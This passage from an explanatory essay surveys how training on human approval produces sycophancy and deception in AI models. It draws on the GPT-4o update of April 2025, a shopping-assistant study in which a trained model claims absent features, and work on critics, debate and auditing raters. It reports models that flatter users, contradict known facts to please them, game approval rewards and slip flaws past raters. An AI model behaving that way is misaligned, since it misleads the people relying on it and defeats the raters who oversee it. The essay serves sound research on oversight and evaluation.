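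The experiments also provide little evidence about influence that builds up slowly. The team tried optimising over conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and it completed the release the next day. The updated assistant flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI published two explanations within days of each other.

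OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the technical details. ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

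Before release, the company had three kinds of evidence about the update's behaviour:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| A trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style |

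OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released the model. Based on what it had seen by Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

In this episode, approval failed as a standard. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. The same kind of ratings had just become part of the training reward, so a model that had learned to please people would also do well in the trial. Only the experts applied a different standard, and OpenAI overruled them.

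But users also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend, and in its first account it thanked the people who spoke up. Complaints and several days of use by a large public seem to have provided information that ratings from a small trial had not. People may enjoy compliments at first but grow to distrust them when they are repeated.

The cause is much less certain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and says that each had looked beneficial alone. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that user ratings *likely* amplified the shift. Neither account reports a version trained without the new signal, or sycophancy rates before and after the changes. The problem could be the thumbs data, its weight relative to the other rewards, or its combination with the other changes. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down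 usually means something went wrong.

The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before releases, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, add an early trial for volunteers. Most of these changes add a check that doesn't depend on users' immediate approval.

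A test elsewhere, with real users of a released product, comes closer to isolating the effect. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicted whether users would give a message a "Love" reaction. The researchers trained assistants with different weights on this signal and randomly assigned users to a baseline, moderate or aggressive version, each of which answered at least a million prompts. A higher weight brought more Love reactions, especially in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version also began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because users often give Love reactions to warm farewells. The measure of success was again the reaction that the training had targeted, so the trial does not show whether the advice got better or worse.

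### When claims stop tracking the facts

*Machine Bullshit* measures truthfulness, which those product trials did not. In its main experiment, a shopping assistant can see a table of product features, while the customer sees only prices. The customer asks for a certain feature, and the researchers control whether the table shows that the cheapest item has it, shows that it doesn't, or leaves the entry blank. They ran 3,600 such scenarios, and another language model classified what the assistant claimed.

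They compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction:

| What the table showed about the feature | Assistant claimed it was present, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The last row matters most because it shows the trained assistant contradicting correct information in its prompt about two times in three. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, by contrast, the policy usually lacked the information it needed.

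To separate confusion from disregard for the truth, the researchers defined a Bullshit Index:

$$\text{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

Here $p$ is the model's belief that a statement is true, estimated from the probability it gives to each option in a multiple-choice question. The variable $y$ is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims the opposite, and $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$. An index near 0 means that the model's claims depend closely on its beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they hardly depend on them. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

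After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers conclude that the model had stopped reporting the facts more than it had become confused about them. The result also fits a simpler description, in which training taught the assistant to say yes whatever the table showed. That would raise the index without any plan to deceive.

The paper also used a regression to estimate how much utility customers lost on their purchases. Paltering (misleading with half-truths) in a reply was associated with a loss of 0.49 points before RLHF and 0.89 after. The loss associated with unverified claims changed little, from 0.58 to 0.53. This is a correlation, but it suggests that paltering became more harmful to the customers who relied on it.

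The result comes from one artificial task and two small Llama models. The labels for misleading language are also unreliable, because people asked to identify the four kinds agreed at a rate barely above chance. The claims about product features are easier to check and are stronger evidence. The trained models came from *RLHS* (2025), which found that customers' satisfaction kept rising during training on users' approval while the true value of their purchases fell. Showing raters the outcome before they gave feedback largely prevented this.

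### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Experiments with real users now show that people can approve of bad advice outside a simulated shop too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. According to Stanford (2026), where some of the team work, participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more likely to return for similar advice.

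A company that trained on trust or return visits would therefore reward these replies. The replies also changed the people doing the rating, a possibility that Carroll and colleagues illustrated with their example of Bob. Some participants may have been right about their quarrels, though, so being less willing to apologise isn't always harmful.

The effect may not extend to every kind of decision. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that chatbots made more sycophantic did not polarise participants' choices. Every model it tested gave more support than opposition to what users were inclined to do. It found only a small rise in this tendency since 2024, which could easily be chance (p = 0.136).

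Anthropic's figures suggest some recent improvement in sycophancy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) quotes the company's automated audit, which scores sycophancy from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, from about 4,000 investigations of each. The difference is small, and the company was testing its own products.

Most of these scores come from AI judges. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that research on sycophancy does not check whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. This omission matters more when a reply merely sounds too warm than when it abandons a correct answer.

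It is also unclear how much of today's sycophancy comes from ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected. Every version with further training did so more often, including those whose further training used example answers but no ratings.

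These findings suggest that RLHF isn't the only cause, but they don't rule out a role for people's approval. The example answers used in training often come from existing models, as OpenAI says some of its own do. If ratings taught those earlier models to give in to users, a new model could learn the habit from their answers before anyone rates its own.

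## Giving raters help and checking them against known answers

As the invented example showed, raters can miss some mistakes as long as they catch enough of those that training would otherwise reward. Developers can give raters help from other AI models or show them an answer's consequences before they judge it. Where the right answers are known, developers can also measure how often raters are fooled. Most of this work relies on things a person can read and check, because a probe of the model's internal activity missed the wrong outputs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

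### Critics that point out flaws

A critic is a model that writes criticisms of an output for raters. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained one to imitate human-written criticisms of summaries. Raters then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either unaided or with up to eight of the critic's suggestions on screen. With the suggestions, they listed about 50% more flaws and rated the model's own summaries 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

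To check whether the extra criticisms were correct, the team had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The people who had planted the flaws judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones, so the raters were not simply accepting whatever the critic suggested. Even with help and no time limit, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. Because aided raters listed more criticisms, the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 per summary to 0.4.

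OpenAI later built CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that criticizes computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, describe the bugs, and then rank several criticisms of each altered program. The team trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train CriticGPT. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

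On real ChatGPT mistakes that earlier raters had caught, contractors preferred reviews by a person with CriticGPT to reviews by a person alone in 60.4% of comparisons. They preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to a person's in 62.8%. Adding a person to CriticGPT did not make the reviews more thorough, but the joint reviews contained fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those by people working alone. Longer reviews from CriticGPT contained more real bugs but also more invented ones, and the team does not know which balance would produce the best ratings for training.

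A test in the paper's appendix comes closer to what raters do in RLHF. Contractors saw two programs for a difficult competition problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed all the tests, without running any code. Reading criticisms of both programs did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had used far more computation to find a correct program, by sampling a great many, than to criticise the programs. They also did not train a policy on critic-assisted ratings, and they warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases.

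### Two advisers instead of one

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on reading questions from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen's team used. The human judges could not read the story, which the debaters had in full. Software marked each quotation that matched the story exactly, and the judges were told to trust only those.

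Judges picked the right answer 60% of the time with no help and 88% of the time after a debate. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 78% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

The team also used AI judges to test what happens when advisers become more persuasive. It generated up to 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that a preference model rated most convincing. The judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when opposing debaters were. This is encouraging because RLHF also selects for whatever convinces the judge, and with an opponent present, that selection improved accuracy. But the team only selected among finished arguments, and reinforcement learning may produce tricks that selection doesn't.

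Khan and colleagues say that without the quotation checker, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way of knowing. The questions were unusually clear-cut, since the team kept only those that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous.

Later experiments used claims that judges already had opinions about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and found them more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Judges with one adviser were 62.8% accurate when the adviser argued for their existing view and 58.7% accurate when it argued against it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate changed far more of people's beliefs from wrong to right than from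 right to wrong, whereas a single adviser made people more confident but no more accurate. Results were mixed when weaker AI models did the judging, so developers can't assume that a model could replace the human judge.

### Help that people lean on

A single adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to outperform. Real assistants are right more often, and people know it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 participants that a chatbot was correct most of the time and let them question it about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The chatbot had correctly answered exactly three of each participant's four questions when asked directly beforehand. Participants scored 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting its answer every time.

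Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. The arguments made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but the planned test found no significant benefit overall. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of such help cause the trouble. At Google DeepMind, they built a model that checks facts by searching the web, quoting evidence, reasoning about it and giving a verdict. The model judged 87.7% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone. But people did better than the model on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The team showed separate groups of raters different parts of the model's work on these sentences.

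| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 69.3% | – | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | Better than unaided (79.3%) | No significant change (64.0%) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | No significant gain | Better than unaided (86%) | Worse than unaided |
| Opposing cases, one for each verdict | No significant gain | No significant change | No significant change |

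Showing raters evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that raised overall accuracy. This result is tentative because the team tested nine forms of help, and the p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

A follow-up used the model's verdict where the model was confident and a majority vote of evidence-assisted raters elsewhere. This scored 91.3% on the full test, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. However, the unaided ratings came from an earlier round, and the pool of raters had practised since then. In a later round, unaided raters had improved, and the same arrangement scored 90.3% with them, so practice may explain part of the gain. By then the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers would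 have to keep adapting the help to their raters' skill.

### Rating after the consequences

Sometimes a rater's mistake is a wrong prediction about what will happen next. A customer who praises a shopping assistant is partly predicting that the television it recommended will suit them, and the assistant can influence that prediction. *RLHS* separates the two. Leaving out the customer's later choices, the value of a purchase before and after its consequences is

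$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\sum_s b(s\mid z)\,U(s) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K resolution or lacking it, and $U(s)$ is what the purchase is worth in that state. The customer's belief $b$ depends on $z$, their state of mind after the conversation. $P$ comes from a simulator that has not seen the conversation. Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to the customer and one without it is worth −1. If the assistant has made the customer 90% sure that the television has 8K, the customer values the purchase at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But if the television lacks 8K, its value in hindsight is −1. The foresight formula has the same form as Lang and colleagues' rating of what probably happened, applied to the future.

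In training, a rater compares the assistants only after a simulated customer has made a choice and the simulator has produced the outcome. The rater was a large language model, so no people supplied training feedback. People tested the trained assistants in an experiment with 200 participants and ten shopping scenarios. Each participant used an assistant trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings.

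| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning whether the purchase met the requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why ordinary ratings would have missed the problem. Straight after the conversation, people liked the two assistants about equally.

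The method depends on the simulator, but *RLHS* argues that the simulator's errors do little harm because they aren't affected by what the assistant said, and so give it no reason to mislead. That protects against flattering descriptions, but the conversation still affects which product the customer buys. If the simulator overrates one television, an assistant can earn reward by selling that one. The outcomes of the paper's shopping tasks are also quick to establish, and the results of a year of medical or career advice would be much harder to predict.

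### When the helper has the raters' blind spots

A critic helps most when it points out flaws that raters would miss, but critics are usually trained on the judgments of people who may miss the same flaws. The summary critic learned from the same pool of people it later assisted. CriticGPT learned from contractors' rankings, so it would have earned little reward for a criticism whose point the contractors couldn't see.

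A developer who knows only the separate error rates of the raters and a critic can't work out how many flaws get past both. Suppose the raters miss half of all flaws and the critic misses 40%. Together they miss 20% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 40% if the raters also miss everything the critic misses.

Planting bugs solves part of the problem, because the person who planted a bug knows it is there even if no other rater would notice it. But it also creates a new blind spot, since CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The fact-checking experiment gives a hint of how much people's and models' mistakes overlap in practice. On its 280 hard sentences, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time overall but only 61.5% where the model was wrong, so some of their mistakes coincided, though far from all. None of these experiments measured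 how much worse the overlap becomes when the helper learns from the raters' own judgements.

A critic doesn't need independent judgement, or even honesty, if the rater can verify each point. Saunders and colleagues note that it is easier to verify a bug than to find one. A rater who is told that a program crashes on an empty list can try an empty list, so a false criticism only wastes the rater's time. The other results fit this, since debate worked with quotations that judges could trust, and the fact-checker helped when it gave raters evidence and let them decide.

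But checking protects raters only from false criticisms, not from flaws the critic never mentions. Raters may even take the absence of criticism as reassurance. Saunders and colleagues found signs that critics omit flaws for reasons besides failing to detect them, since their models could often detect that a summary was flawed but not describe the flaw. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

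### Auditing the raters

Developers can find out how often raters are fooled, with or without help, by running an audit in every round of training:

1. Take a random sample of the latest policy's outputs and mix them in with the raters' ordinary work.
2. Have automatic tests, or experts with no time limit, establish which outputs are right.
3. Calculate the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters approved.
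4. Compare it with the rate for earlier versions of the policy.

The sample has to be new each time, or it will become outdated as Ziegler and colleagues' test items did.

The number of wrong outputs needed from each version is approximately

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the false positive rates before and after training and $\bar p$ is their average. The constant 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 41% to 65%, as in one of Wen and colleagues' runs, $n$ is 67. Smaller rises are much more expensive to detect.

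| Rise in the false positive rate | Wrong outputs needed per version | Outputs to check if half are wrong | Outputs to check if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% to 65% | 67 | 134 | 670 |
| 41% to 51% | 389 | 778 | 3,890 |
| 41% to 46% | 1,543 | 3,086 | 15,430 |

A few hundred expert checks cost little compared with the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2, so a small team could have caught an effect as large as Wen's. The figures assume the verdicts are independent, so an audit in which a few people each judge many outputs needs a larger sample. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time even if nothing had changed.

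The false positive rate can rise without the policy becoming more persuasive, because an improving policy stops making obvious mistakes and the ones that remain are harder to spot. Wen's team dealt with this by comparing versions on questions that both got wrong. Developers should also track approved wrong outputs as a share of *all* outputs, which can fall even while the false positive rate rises.

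A second opinion from the same pool of raters can't replace a known correct answer. McAleese and colleagues looked at ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had called "flawless". A second contractor working alone rated such answers much lower only 6% of the time, compared with 24% when the critic model had flagged a problem and the second contractor read its criticism. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some contractors may have accepted a false criticism. Even so, agreement between two unaided raters was evidently weak proof that an answer had no serious flaw.

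Developers also have to keep the audit out of training. If they keep choosing whichever version does best on it, they will begin to select policies that suit its experts and tests, including the flaws in both.

### Where there is no answer key

Audits work well for code with thorough tests, mathematics with checkable answers, and questions about a document that experts can read in full. To audit an agent's work, experts need a fuller record than the log, because the log may not show a failure, and experts who rely on it could then miss the failure as easily as raters.

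Nobody can look up the right tone for a condolence letter or the right advice about a marriage. Experts can still check any facts in a response, and developers can ask people months later whether the advice helped. But people who followed bad advice may have come to approve of it, as Bob did with his conspiracy theories, and those who followed good advice can't know how the alternative would have turned out.
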